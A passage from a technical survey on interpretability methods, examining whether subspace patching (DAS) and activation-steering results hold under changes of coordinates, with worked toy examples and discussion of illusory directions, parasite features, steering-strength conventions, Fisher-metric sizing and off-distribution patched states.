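If the activations don't vary along some direction, $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Dropping the combinations of activations that are constant preserves the invariance, because they stay constant in any linear coordinates. Adding a small number to every variance before inverting, the usual numerical fix, breaks the invariance. So does dropping every direction whose variance is below some cutoff, because rescaling can move a direction across the cutoff.

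Researchers could test the method on networks built to run a known algorithm. They would train a plain search and a whitened search on each network, repeat both after a known linear change of coordinates, and check how often each search ranks the built-in algorithm above a rival on new inputs.

### A patch along a dormant direction

Even without a change of coordinates, a rotation search can find a subspace that the network does not seem to use. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies its input $x$. It stores $x$ as three activations, $(x, 0, x)$, and its decoder adds twice the second to the third. The first unit is disconnected because the decoder does not use it. The second is dormant because it is always 0, although changing it would change the output, and the third carries $x$ to the decoder.

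With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). They differ by 4 in the first unit, and patching along (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, splits that difference equally between the first two units. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5. The patch takes the difference from the disconnected first unit and changes the output through the dormant second unit, leaving the third unit, which normally carries the signal, unchanged.

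Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object identification task. The task requires tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream and later heads read it, while the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes little. They used DAS to search for a single direction in that block's 3,072 hidden activations, and again in the residual stream just after the layer. The test set used new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

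They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. At 100% the model has no preference left, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name. They also split each direction into a part in the null space (the directions that the next matrix maps to zero) and a part in the row space (everything perpendicular to the null space). The residual stream has no exact null space, so there they used the directions that don't affect the queries of three later heads.

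| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| Its row-space part only | 14% | 128% |
| Its null-space part only | 0% | 14% |

Removing the direction's null-space part barely changes its effect in the residual stream but eliminates most of its effect in the feed-forward block. Patching the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer. In a control experiment, DAS found a direction in a block with random weights, scaled to produce outputs of the usual size, and its effect was even stronger than that of the direction in the real block. So the direction's existence depends more on the block's position, between heads that write a feature and heads that read it, than on what the block has learned. Makelov and colleagues expect most feed-forward blocks in that position to contain such a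 direction.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, where a patch along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This helps explain why ROME, a method that edits a fact by adding a simple correction to one block's output matrix, works even in layers that don't appear to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, the researchers could closely imitate ROME's edits by intervening along one direction, and the imitation failed once they removed that direction's null-space part.

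### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, repeated the GPT-2 small experiment and got similar IIA scores, 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block. They object to calling the feed-forward result an illusion. Activations vary across inputs in many directions, and nothing keeps that variation out of the next matrix's null space, so a direction the network uses will usually have a component there. They regard this as normal for distributed representations.

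They try to show that the row-space test rejects even the good direction in the copying network. The third unit, (0, 0, 1), splits into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a row-space part (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching from 5 into 1 along the row-space part gives 1.8, which is a fifth of the full change from 1 to 5.

The calculation is flawed because the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45. Scaling the vector to length 1 gives a patched state of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which is the full effect. The supposedly illusory direction therefore passes the corrected test as well, although Wu and colleagues write that scaling it up would strengthen their case. The decoder has only one output, so its row space is a single line, and patching along that line always replaces the output. The example shows that the test can't distinguish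 the two directions in this network, which is a weaker conclusion than the one Wu and colleagues draw.

Wu and colleagues are partly right to doubt the GPT-2 evidence. The patch in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. They add that a small shift can remove half of a weak preference. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measured effect is about 50%, though the answer is unchanged. But GPT-2 small's preference averages 33 to 1, and removing 47% of it on the logarithmic scale leaves roughly 6.5 to 1. Wu and colleagues' own results also show that a component with a low IIA can still matter. Earlier work had identified two heads in layer 8 as important. The heads' IIA is 0% when they are patched one at a time and under 20% when they are patched together, yet leaving either out of a patch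 on all the heads causes the largest drops in IIA.

The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, so its success is weak evidence about how the model stores facts. The name-position experiment doesn't have this problem because it tested on new names and templates.

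### Null spaces without right angles

Part of the dispute comes from treating the null space and the row space as equally objective. If an invertible matrix $A$ changes the hidden coordinates, the next matrix $W$ becomes $WA^{-1}$. A direction $n$ with $Wn = 0$ becomes $An$, and $WA^{-1}An$ is still 0, so $A$ maps the old null space to the new one. The row space is the set of directions perpendicular to the null space. Because $A$ need not preserve right angles, it generally does not map the old row space to the new one.

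Rescaling one ReLU unit can reverse the result of the row-space test. Suppose a layer has three units, and its decoder outputs $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$ without using $h_3$. If the base is (1, 3, 0) and the source is (3, 1, 4), the first output is 4 for both inputs. The orthogonal patch along (1, 1, 1) raises it to 6.67. The row-space part of this direction is (1, 1, 0), and patching along it changes nothing, so the direction is illusory according to the test.

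If we double the first unit's activation and have the decoder halve it, the direction becomes (2, 1, 1) and its row-space part becomes (2, 1, 0). Patching along the direction then raises the first output to 7.33, and patching along the row-space part raises it to 6.4. The row-space part keeps 72% of the effect, up from none before, so the direction would probably pass.

This weakens arguments on both sides. Makelov and colleagues report a direction with a large null-space part, but the size of that part depends on the coordinates. Wu and colleagues' point that faithful directions need not be perpendicular to the null space also depends on the coordinates, because some linear change of coordinates makes any direction outside the null space perpendicular to it. The whole-block result of −8% does not depend on the block's internal coordinates. Makelov and colleagues can still defend the row-space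 figures by appealing to the stored basis, since GPT-2's feed-forward blocks use a smooth variant of ReLU that does not allow rescaling.

A better test would take the direction $v$ found in the hidden layer, compute the direction $Wv$ in which $v$ changes the block's output, and patch the output along $Wv$. Both $Wv$ and the outputs are the same for every linear description of the hidden layer. The patch relies on right angles in the residual stream, but the known weight symmetry there is a rotation, which preserves them. In the three-unit example, the patch leaves the first output at 4 before and after the rescaling.

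The two groups agree that coordinates matter in the copying network. Makelov and colleagues show that in a suitably rotated basis, the "illusory" direction carries the signal, while one of the other two axes is disconnected and the other is dormant. Wu and colleagues see two valid abstractions of one network, much as $x - x + x$ contains two copies of $x$. For GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues answer that a similar rotation would have to mix the feed-forward block's activations with the residual stream. They regard the boundaries between components as meaningful because attention heads and feed-forward blocks tend to do different jobs.

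Whole-block patching can't rule out that the block contains two signals about name position that cancel, because any zero effect can be written as the sum of two opposite effects. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but find it implausible, since the same cancelling pair would have to exist in nearly every block between the writing and reading heads, including one with random weights. Theirs seems the better reading of the evidence, although it rests on plausibility rather than an invariant measurement.

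### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a search can link any direction that distinguishes between inputs to any direction that steers outputs, even if the network never connects them. They call the result a parasite feature. It shows that the problem can arise without a disconnected or dormant direction.

Their thought experiment starts with an English language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They then add a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so adding it can't change the model's outputs. But a patch that measures this neuron and writes along the direction for verb number can make "the man" take "are" whenever the source sentence is about a woman. By the usual test, the model now seems to contain a variable that turns gender into verb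 number.

Whether a linear map can build such a link depends on how far it must amplify the difference between source and base. Suppose the two classes of input lie more than $c$ on either side of zero along the discriminating direction, and vary by at most $r$ within a class. Along the steering direction, the output switches beyond a threshold $s$ on either side of zero. No normal state is farther than $m$ from zero or closer than $g$ to a threshold. A patch between classes must move the state by up to $m + s$, and a patch within a class must move it by less than $g$. An amplification $a$ achieves both if

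$$\frac{m + s}{2c} < a < \frac{g}{r}.$$

By the theorem, if such an $a$ exists and the two directions aren't parallel, some invertible linear map makes the algorithm match. The network must also give the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes, because patching an input with itself changes nothing.

Rotations can't amplify differences, so the best they can do is patch along the direction halfway between the discriminating and steering directions. This moves the state along the steering direction by half the difference along the discriminating direction, plus half of any difference along the steering direction. The theorem for rotations therefore has much stronger conditions, namely that $c > m + s$ and that the spreads within each class along the two directions add up to less than $2g$.

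This protection depends on the choice of scale. Suppose every sentence has the value −3 along the steering direction and the verb turns plural above 2, so the patch must add more than 5. The gender neuron differs by 2 between classes, so an orthogonal patch in the plane of the two directions adds at most 1, which is too little. If the neuron's values were −10 and +10, the patch could add up to 10, which is enough. Nothing else in the model would need to change, because the neuron has no outgoing weights. A search over linear maps would find the parasite at either scale.

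In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps that rotate the whole activation and stretch it within one plane, then patched a single coordinate. These maps can produce every one-coordinate patch that an invertible linear map can, because the direction a patch measures and the direction it writes along always lie in a common plane. The experiments therefore test the full linear class, although Sutter and colleagues describe the maps as only slightly more expressive than rotations.

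The first task was to make the subject's gender control the verb's number in Pythia-1b. All the subjects were singular, and training used 400 sentence pairs. On 50 held-out pairs, the linear maps shifted the model strongly towards the wanted verb form, more than rotations did. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best linear map multiplied the odds of the wanted form by about 17 and the best rotation by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, both multiplied the odds by about 12, so rotations may find parasites too.

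Nobody would propose that English models work this way, so a parasite here is harmless. The second task used a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, the ones digits sum to more than 9 and a 1 carries into the tens. Replacing the carry with its value from 18 + 11, where there is none, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to locate this variable in an earlier benchmark. Sutter and colleagues located it with linear maps trained on 34,400 pairs, most clearly in layer 20. Carrying does affect the tens digit in ordinary addition, so calling this feature a parasite requires evidence from further tests.

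### Controls for a searched subspace

Running the search on untrained networks shows how much it can achieve by itself. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports that DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small random networks, but could once the hidden layer was far wider than the 16-dimensional input. A trained network can therefore be compared fairly only with a random one of the same width. Even then, a low score on the random network doesn't show that the trained one is free of parasites, because training may have created the steering direction that a parasite needs. Randomising only the suspected component, as Makelov and colleagues did, is more informative because it leaves the rest of the trained model intact.

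Testing on held-out inputs exposes a map that has memorised its training examples, but not a parasite, because a parasite's two directions can both work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues confirmed this by having Llama name the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". They trained a map to make the topic control the answer, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. Patching between topics still multiplied the odds of the wanted answer by about 37 on nouns and adjectives absent from training.

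Changing the target is more revealing. Sutter and colleagues kept the carry as the discriminating variable but trained maps to change the sum by a number other than 10. The maps were at least 96.6% accurate for every number from 1 to 9. A carry should not change a sum by 7, so success at changing it by 10 is poor evidence that the model uses the direction found. The same control would suit any searched subspace, because the original score means little if the search can also connect the variable to outputs it shouldn't affect.

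Ablation tests whether the network needs the subspace. Llama normally gets 99.1% of the sums right. It got 98.8% with the plane found in layer 20 removed, while removing random planes gave 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. The drop is small, but it is about two and a half times that spread, so it may not be pure chance. Sutter and colleagues note that language models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop is good but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't use the plane. The result also applies only to this plane, and Llama may well represent the carry in some other way, perhaps nonlinearly.

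The most direct check is to map the outputs across the plane. Sutter and colleagues moved randomly chosen prompts to points all over it and recorded how the answer changed. For ordinary subject–verb agreement in Pythia, each group of prompts lay in the region that produced its own verb form. Sums with and without a carry also formed separate clusters, but both lay in a region where the answer didn't change. The answer rose or fell by 10 only on either side of that region, away from where the sums normally lie. Moving a sum from one cluster to the other therefore has no effect, and the patch works only because it replaces one coordinate of the plane and keeps the other.

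Sutter and colleagues also cite the right angle between the discriminating and steering directions in these maps. This is weaker evidence, because a linear change of coordinates in the plane would alter the angle but not whether the two clusters lie in the same output region.

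## How to measure the size of an intervention

Researchers also intervene on a network by steering, which means adding a vector to its activations. They replace $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction they associate with some behaviour, such as politeness, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The experimenter chooses how far to move the activations, whereas in patching the source input determines this. Comparing two vectors "at equal strength" therefore requires a measure of size, usually Euclidean length, which a reparameterization can change.

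### Recipes for the strength

Let the new coordinates be $h' = Ah + b$, with $A$ invertible. The transported intervention is

$$A(h + \alpha v) + b = h' + \alpha A v,$$

so a recipe for choosing the added vector survives if it gives $Av$ in the new coordinates whenever it gave $v$ in the old ones. (Under a nonlinear map, the transported intervention adds a different vector at each activation, so it no longer amounts to adding one fixed vector.)

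Adding a raw difference of class means has the same effect under every such map. In contrastive activation addition (CAA), the experimenter computes this difference, $v$, by subtracting the average activation on prompts without a behaviour from the average on prompts with it. The map turns $v$ into $Av$, because the shift $b$ cancels in the subtraction. In the toy network, if the two averages are (0, 1) and (2, 3), then $v = (2, 2)$. The shear turns the averages into (1, 1) and (5, 3), so the difference becomes (4, 2). Adding the difference with $\alpha = 1$ raises the output by 4 in both descriptions.

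Many experimenters first scale the vector to length 1, and the two coordinate systems then no longer agree. The unit vectors are (0.71, 0.71) before the shear and (0.89, 0.45) after it, and adding them raises the output by 1.41 and 0.89 respectively, so "strength 1 along the unit vector" describes two different interventions on the same network. In general, if $v$ has length 1, adding $\alpha Av/\|Av\|$ in the new coordinates has the same effect as adding $(\alpha/\|Av\|)v$ in the old ones, not $\alpha v$. The two interventions agree for every $v$ only if $A$ preserves all lengths.

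Some recent work uses relative strengths instead. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports the added vector's length relative to the typical size of the residual stream at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the length to a fraction of the length of the activation being steered, and describes that fraction as having the same meaning at every layer and in every model. A rotation with one overall scale factor preserves this fraction, because it scales the activation and the added vector equally. A shear does not preserve it, and neither does a shift, which changes how far the activation is from zero.

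| Length of the added vector | Rise in output, original network | Rise in output, sheared network | Changes of coordinates that preserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference of means | 4 | 4 | Any invertible linear map, plus a shift |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.89 | Rotations and reflections, plus a shift |
| Length of the current activation, here (0, 1) | 1.41 | 1.26 | Rotations and reflections, with one overall scale |

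Measuring an intervention's size relative to the activations is useful in practice because an overall rescaling doesn't change the result. If a model applies RMSNorm before every block and before the output, doubling everything it writes to the residual stream leaves its function unchanged, because each normalisation divides out the factor (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). A unit vector is then half as large relative to the activations as it was before. This doesn't show that a fraction of 0.3 means the same at layer 5 as at layer 20, because the two layers have different activations rather than two descriptions of the same ones.

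Yao and colleagues find that researchers mix these conventions, sometimes within one analysis. CAA equalises vector lengths across behaviours within a layer, while the related method Activation Addition does not rescale them, so the same coefficient can produce displacements of different sizes. Yao and colleagues also discuss Arditi and colleagues' finding that a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests. One experiment in that work adds the raw difference of means, which is well defined in any linear coordinates. Another removes each activation's component along that direction, which depends on which directions count as perpendicular.

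Random noise has the same problem as unit vectors. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction has covariance $\sigma^2 I$, and transporting it by $A$ changes the covariance to $\sigma^2 AA^\top$ unless $A$ is a rotation or reflection. In the toy network, independent noise of variance 1 on each unit gives the output a variance of 2 before the shear and 1 after it. If the noise covariance is instead proportional to the activation covariance, it stays proportional by the same factor under every affine map. Vector length measured in whitened activations is also unchanged by these maps. Both depend on the inputs used to estimate the activation covariance.

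### Steering with a probe's weights

A linear probe's reading is $w^\top h$. Its weights transform like the measuring vector of a patch, so they become $w' = A^{-\top}w$ in the new coordinates. Researchers often add a probe's weights to the activations as if they were a steering vector. Adding $w'$ in the new coordinates is equivalent to adding

$$A^{-1}A^{-\top}w = (A^\top A)^{-1}w$$

in the old ones. Its direction, and not just its length, differs from that of $w$ unless $w$ is an eigenvector of $A^\top A$.

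A probe that reads $h_2$ in the toy network has weights (0, 1). The shear doesn't change $h_2$, so the probe has the same weights in the new coordinates. Adding this vector to the hidden state raises the output by 1 in the original network but doesn't change it in the sheared one, whose decoder uses only the first unit. The intervention on the sheared network is equivalent to adding (−1, 1) in the original coordinates. Both interventions raise the probe's reading by 1, so the reading doesn't determine which is right.

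Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning probe weights into steering vectors that is consistent under all invertible linear maps is one that always returns zero. Take a probe that reads $h_1$. Any map that keeps $h_1$ leaves the probe's weights unchanged, so under a consistent rule it must also leave the steering vector unchanged. But such a map can multiply $h_2$ by any nonzero number and add any multiple of $h_1$ to it, and no nonzero vector stays fixed under all these maps. Converting a probe into a steering vector therefore requires an inner product, which is a choice of lengths and angles. Retraining the probe in the new coordinates doesn't avoid this choice if the training penalises large weights, because the usual penalty is based on Euclidean length.

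### Different vectors with the same effect

Two different vectors can also have the same effect in a single network, without any change of coordinates. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a model's behaviour therefore cannot identify the steering vector for a trait. The first ambiguity they describe is in the vector's length, since doubling $v$ and halving its coefficient $\alpha$ changes nothing. The second is in its direction. To first order, steering changes the model's output scores by $\alpha Jv$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the activations. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some nonzero $v_0$, then adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ leaves the first-order effect unchanged.

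The argument works only if such a $v_0$ exists. $J$ has a row for every vocabulary item and a column for every activation, so it has far more rows than columns and its shape doesn't guarantee a null space. $J$ also changes with the prompt, and the same $v_0$ would have to work for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the null space from the activations. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, activations on 200 prompts varied appreciably in only 59 of 4,096 directions. But if each prompt supplies one vector, 200 prompts can show variation in at most 199 directions. A direction in which activations don't vary can also still affect the output, like the dormant unit in the copying network. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the activations' null space coincides with that of $J$.

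They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. For each trait, they computed the mean difference over 50 pairs of prompts, then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1. On 100 new prompts, classifiers gave almost the same scores to texts generated with the two vectors, with average differences of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations in the two models. They also tried the direction along which the activations varied most. Its cosine similarity to the mean difference ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. But in a later test that also used other kinds of prompts, adding the perpendicular vector changed the scores for some traits by about 0.7 standard deviations on the original kind of prompt. They attributed this to noisy classifiers.

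Similar scores are weak evidence of equal effects, because two vectors can score alike when neither has much effect, and a vector of length 1 is a tiny addition if $v$ is long. A further test measured the output scores directly, using a perpendicular vector as long as $v$. Adding this vector moved the output scores by 54% to 105% as much as adding $v$ did, whereas a vector in the null space would not have moved them at all.

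Venkatesh and Kurapath also emphasise that adding the perpendicular vector moved the scores 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length. But a random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to $v$, so replacing $v$ moves the activation about 1.41 times as far as adding a perpendicular vector. That alone would give a ratio of about 0.71, and all five Qwen ratios are between 0.67 and 0.73. The experiments therefore show that classifiers fail to detect large changes in the outputs, but not that many vectors have the same effect on the outputs.

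The ambiguity exists in the toy network, where (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect on the output. But they produce different states, and a new decoder that read only $h_1$ would give different outputs for them. By contrast, (0, 1) in the original network and (1, 1) in the sheared one are the same vector in two coordinate systems. Adding each to its own network produces the same state, so everything afterwards is identical at any strength. Venkatesh and Kurapath make the same distinction and point out that the transported vector works only if the next layer's weights change too. In the original toy network, where those weights are unchanged, adding (1, 1) raises the output by 2.

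### An inner product from the vocabulary

The way a model uses its activations might supply a unit of size if stored coordinates can't. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) starts from the last step of a language model, which compares a final vector with a vector $\gamma$ for each word in the vocabulary. Training depends only on the output probabilities, which determine these vectors at best up to an invertible linear map. Training alone therefore doesn't determine an inner product, so the paper adds a principle about meaning.

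Their principle is that two concepts that can vary independently should have perpendicular directions. Language and gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. An inner product with this property is a causal inner product. To find one, they assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. This leads to a family of inner products, from which they use

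$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle = \gamma^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma',$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the word vectors. The result is the same in all linear coordinates, because the covariance changes along with the vectors. It also converts a concept's direction among the word vectors, which works like a probe, into a steering vector, $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma_W$.

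In LLaMA-2 7B, most of the 27 concepts they examined were nearly perpendicular to each other under this inner product, though related concepts, such as pairs of languages, were less so. Adding the gender vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". Yao and colleagues cite Golechha and colleagues, who argue that near-perpendicular directions are common in high dimensions and that whitening can produce them. The angles alone are therefore limited evidence that the inner product reflects meaning.

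The larger problem for measuring size is that the principle determines which directions are at right angles but not how long they are. In a $d$-dimensional space it leaves $d$ positive numbers free, and Park, Choe and Veitch set them all to 1 because they have no principle for choosing them. These numbers determine the length of each concept's direction, and so how large a step in gender counts as equal to a given step in language. Giving a rare word the same weight as "the" in the covariance is also a choice.

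Hu and colleagues propose a different inner product, based on the activations. It makes a model's building blocks, which they call atoms, perpendicular and equal in length, on the grounds that nothing justifies treating them differently. Both inner products can be invariant under linear changes of coordinates, but the longer of two vectors under one may be the shorter under the other.

The work that introduced the causal inner product judged steering by differences between output scores, such as those for "king" and "queen". Park, Nief and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind that work, later objected that such a difference can stay constant while the probabilities of both words change a great deal. They prefer to measure the change in the whole probability distribution.

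### Size as change in the output

The KL divergence between the output probabilities before and after an intervention is zero if nothing changes and never negative, so its first-order term vanishes. For a small added vector $\delta$, this leaves

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J.$$

Here $J$ contains the derivatives of the final vector with respect to the steered layer, and $H$ is the covariance of the word vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. $G$ is the output Fisher metric. Under a change of coordinates $A$, $\delta$ becomes $A\delta$ and $G$ becomes $A^{-\top}GA^{-1}$, so the size of the intervention stays the same.

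Suppose the toy network's output is the score for "yes" and the score for "no" is always 0. At the base (0, 1), "yes" has a probability of 0.73, and

$$G = 0.197\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding (0, 0.1) should cause a divergence of 0.00098, and the true value is 0.00097. After the shear, the added vector is (0.1, 0.1) and the matrix has 0.197 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the predicted divergence is still 0.00098.

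Picozzi checked the formula in 11 language models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, at a quarter, half and three-quarters of their depth. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Calculus guarantees agreement for small enough steps, so the experiment mainly confirms that the calculation works in real models at usable step sizes. With larger steps in the same models, the prediction became too high, and the ratio averaged 0.918, 0.860 and 0.755 at three increasing step sizes. The prediction is also too high in the toy network when adding (0, 3), where the predicted divergence is 0.88 and the actual divergence is 0.51.

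One can avoid the approximation by measuring the divergence itself. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares steering vectors by searching for the strength at which each changes the outputs by about 0.1 on neutral prompts. The vector's original length then makes no difference. With size defined this way, one vector can't have a larger total effect than another of the same size, but it can put more of that effect where the experimenter wants it. If $s$ is the score for the target behaviour and $\kappa$ is the permitted divergence, the change in $s$ is approximately

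$$\sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{v^\top \nabla s}{\sqrt{v^\top G\, v}}.$$

The metric $G$ also makes it possible to convert a probe into a steering vector. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for the vector that changes a probe's reading by a set amount while changing the output as little as possible. This vector is proportional to $G^{-1}q$, where $q$ is the gradient of the reading with respect to the steered layer's activations, and it transforms correctly under every invertible linear map.

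One experiment used the new method to change verb forms, such as "run" to "runs", and measured how much the probabilities of unrelated words moved. In GPT-2 Small, CAA caused 1.42 times as much unwanted change as the new method in the median case, but it did better than the new method in 31% of cases. Replacing $G$ with the identity caused 1.30 times as much. The unwanted change was measured as a KL divergence, so the test favoured the new method, which was designed to keep KL divergence low.

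### Coordinates return through the damping term

$G$ usually has no usable inverse, because many directions barely affect the next word. Park, Nief and colleagues give the example of a text after which only "father" and "uncle" are likely. $H$ then reflects only the difference between those two words and gives no information about the direction from "father" to "mother". The standard remedy, called damping, is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting. But the identity matrix encodes Euclidean length in the researcher's coordinates.

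In the toy network, every vector that raises the output by 1 causes the same divergence, and damping selects the shortest. The shortest vector is (0.5, 0.5) in the original coordinates. In the sheared coordinates it is (1, 0), which corresponds to (1, 0) in the original ones. Both vectors have the same effect on the output, but an analyst who took the selected vector as the network's own direction for "yes" would get a different answer in each coordinate system.

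Picozzi measured this effect on 12 prompts at the final activation of Pythia-410M, using changes of coordinates that stretched some directions up to 100 times more than others. When the damping matrix changed along with the coordinates, the method reproduced the original direction with a relative error below $10^{-12}$. When Picozzi reset the matrix to the identity, the smallest relative error was 0.54 and the median was 1.23, which means the error was longer than the original vector. Changing the matrix with the coordinates makes the result consistent, but the result still depends on the coordinates in which the model was originally stored. Damping with the inverse covariance of the activations would avoid this, though the result would then depend on the inputs used to compute the covariance.

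### What the metric leaves out

The metric depends on the prompt. In the toy network, a small step from the state (2, 3), where "yes" is already almost certain, counts for about 30 times less than the same step from (0, 1). A vector for use on many prompts therefore needs a metric averaged over a chosen set of prompts. Picozzi tried this in four models, learning each vector from four prompts and averaging the metric over four others, the reference prompts. On eight new prompts, the vectors shifted the target behaviour in the intended direction on average. At equal strength on the learning prompts, they changed continuations of the reference prompts three to six times less than Euclidean steering did. Steering with a metric computed from the learning prompts alone changed those continuations at least twice as much as steering with the reference-prompt metric.

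$G$ also covers only the next token. Later tokens can attend to a steered activation, so a vector might not affect the next token but still change an answer many tokens later. *SteerCheck* reduces this problem by measuring the divergence over 16 tokens, but its budget applies only to that horizon and to the neutral prompts and model setting it used. Over any horizon, KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely outputs. If steering raised the probability of a dangerous reply from one in a billion to one in ten thousand, the divergence would be only about 0.0001, a thousandth of *SteerCheck*'s budget.

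## What patched activations outside the normal range show

A patch can put a network into a state that none of its inputs produce. Suppose the toy network's inputs only ever give states with $h_2 = h_1 + 1$. The base (0, 1) and the source (2, 3) both fit this pattern, but patching $h_1$ gives (2, 1), which doesn't. The shear turns the pattern into $h_1' = 2h_2' - 1$ and the patched state into (3, 1), which breaks the new pattern as well. No other change of coordinates would help. If $S$ is the set of states that the inputs produce, a reparameterization turns it into $T(S)$, and because $T$ is invertible,

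$$h \in S \iff T(h) \in T(S).$$

An activation that is off-distribution in one description is therefore off-distribution in all of them. The output of 3 is also invariant, but it reflects only how the decoder handles a state that no input produces. Two networks can give the same output on every input and still handle such a state differently, as the pair that stored $a$ twice did. So a patching result can be invariant without describing how the network normally operates.

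Exact membership in $S$ is too strict to be much use in a language model, though. The possible prompts are countable, so they produce only countably many states in a continuous space. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that adding a steering vector, whether random or a difference of class means, almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces. One can construct a vector that exactly reaches another prompt's state, but then the states at the next token almost surely differ. The theorem covers added vectors but not subspace patches, and it doesn't establish how close a steered state comes to natural ones. When researchers call an activation off-distribution, they usually mean that it is far from natural states or in a region where natural states are rare, and both properties can change with the coordinates.

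### Why patches leave the natural set

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how often interventions produce activations outside the normal range and when this matters. In their simplest example, the states of one class fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin. Patching the first coordinate of a source state $(r, 0)$ into a base state $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre.

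They prove that if coordinate patches never leave a set, the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. The proof builds any such combination one coordinate at a time, patching in each value from a state in the set that has it. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes qualify. If we rotate such a box by 45 degrees, patches along the stored axes can leave it, but the transported patches still can't.

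The same reasoning works for a subspace patch with projection $P$. The patched state is $Ph_{\text{source}} + (h_{\text{base}} - Ph_{\text{base}})$, so patches stay inside $S$ exactly when every value of the replaced part $Ph$ that occurs in $S$ can occur with every value of the kept part $h - Ph$ that does. This condition involves only how $P$ splits activations, so it holds in every linear coordinate system or in none.

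Real activations will rarely meet the condition, and experimenters have little reason to want them to. They patch one variable to try to separate it from others that vary with it on natural inputs. If every combination of values occurred naturally, they could choose an input with the combination they needed.

### A decision that flips through a silent unit

In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, an intervention gives the expected answer by an unnatural route. A layer has four activations, which feed three ReLU units:

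$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5), \\ u_2 &= \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5), \\ u_3 &= \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4). \end{aligned}$$

The network outputs "A" if the three units add up to more than 0, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The intervention adds the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class-B state.

| State | Layer | Units | Sum |
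|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Class B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Class B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Class B, first, after the intervention | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, after the intervention | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

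The intervention looks like a complete success because both answers change to "A", but the first answer changes only because of the third unit, which is inactive on all four natural states. Grant and colleagues call a route like this a hidden pathway. The second answer changes through the first unit, which is also active on a natural class-A state.

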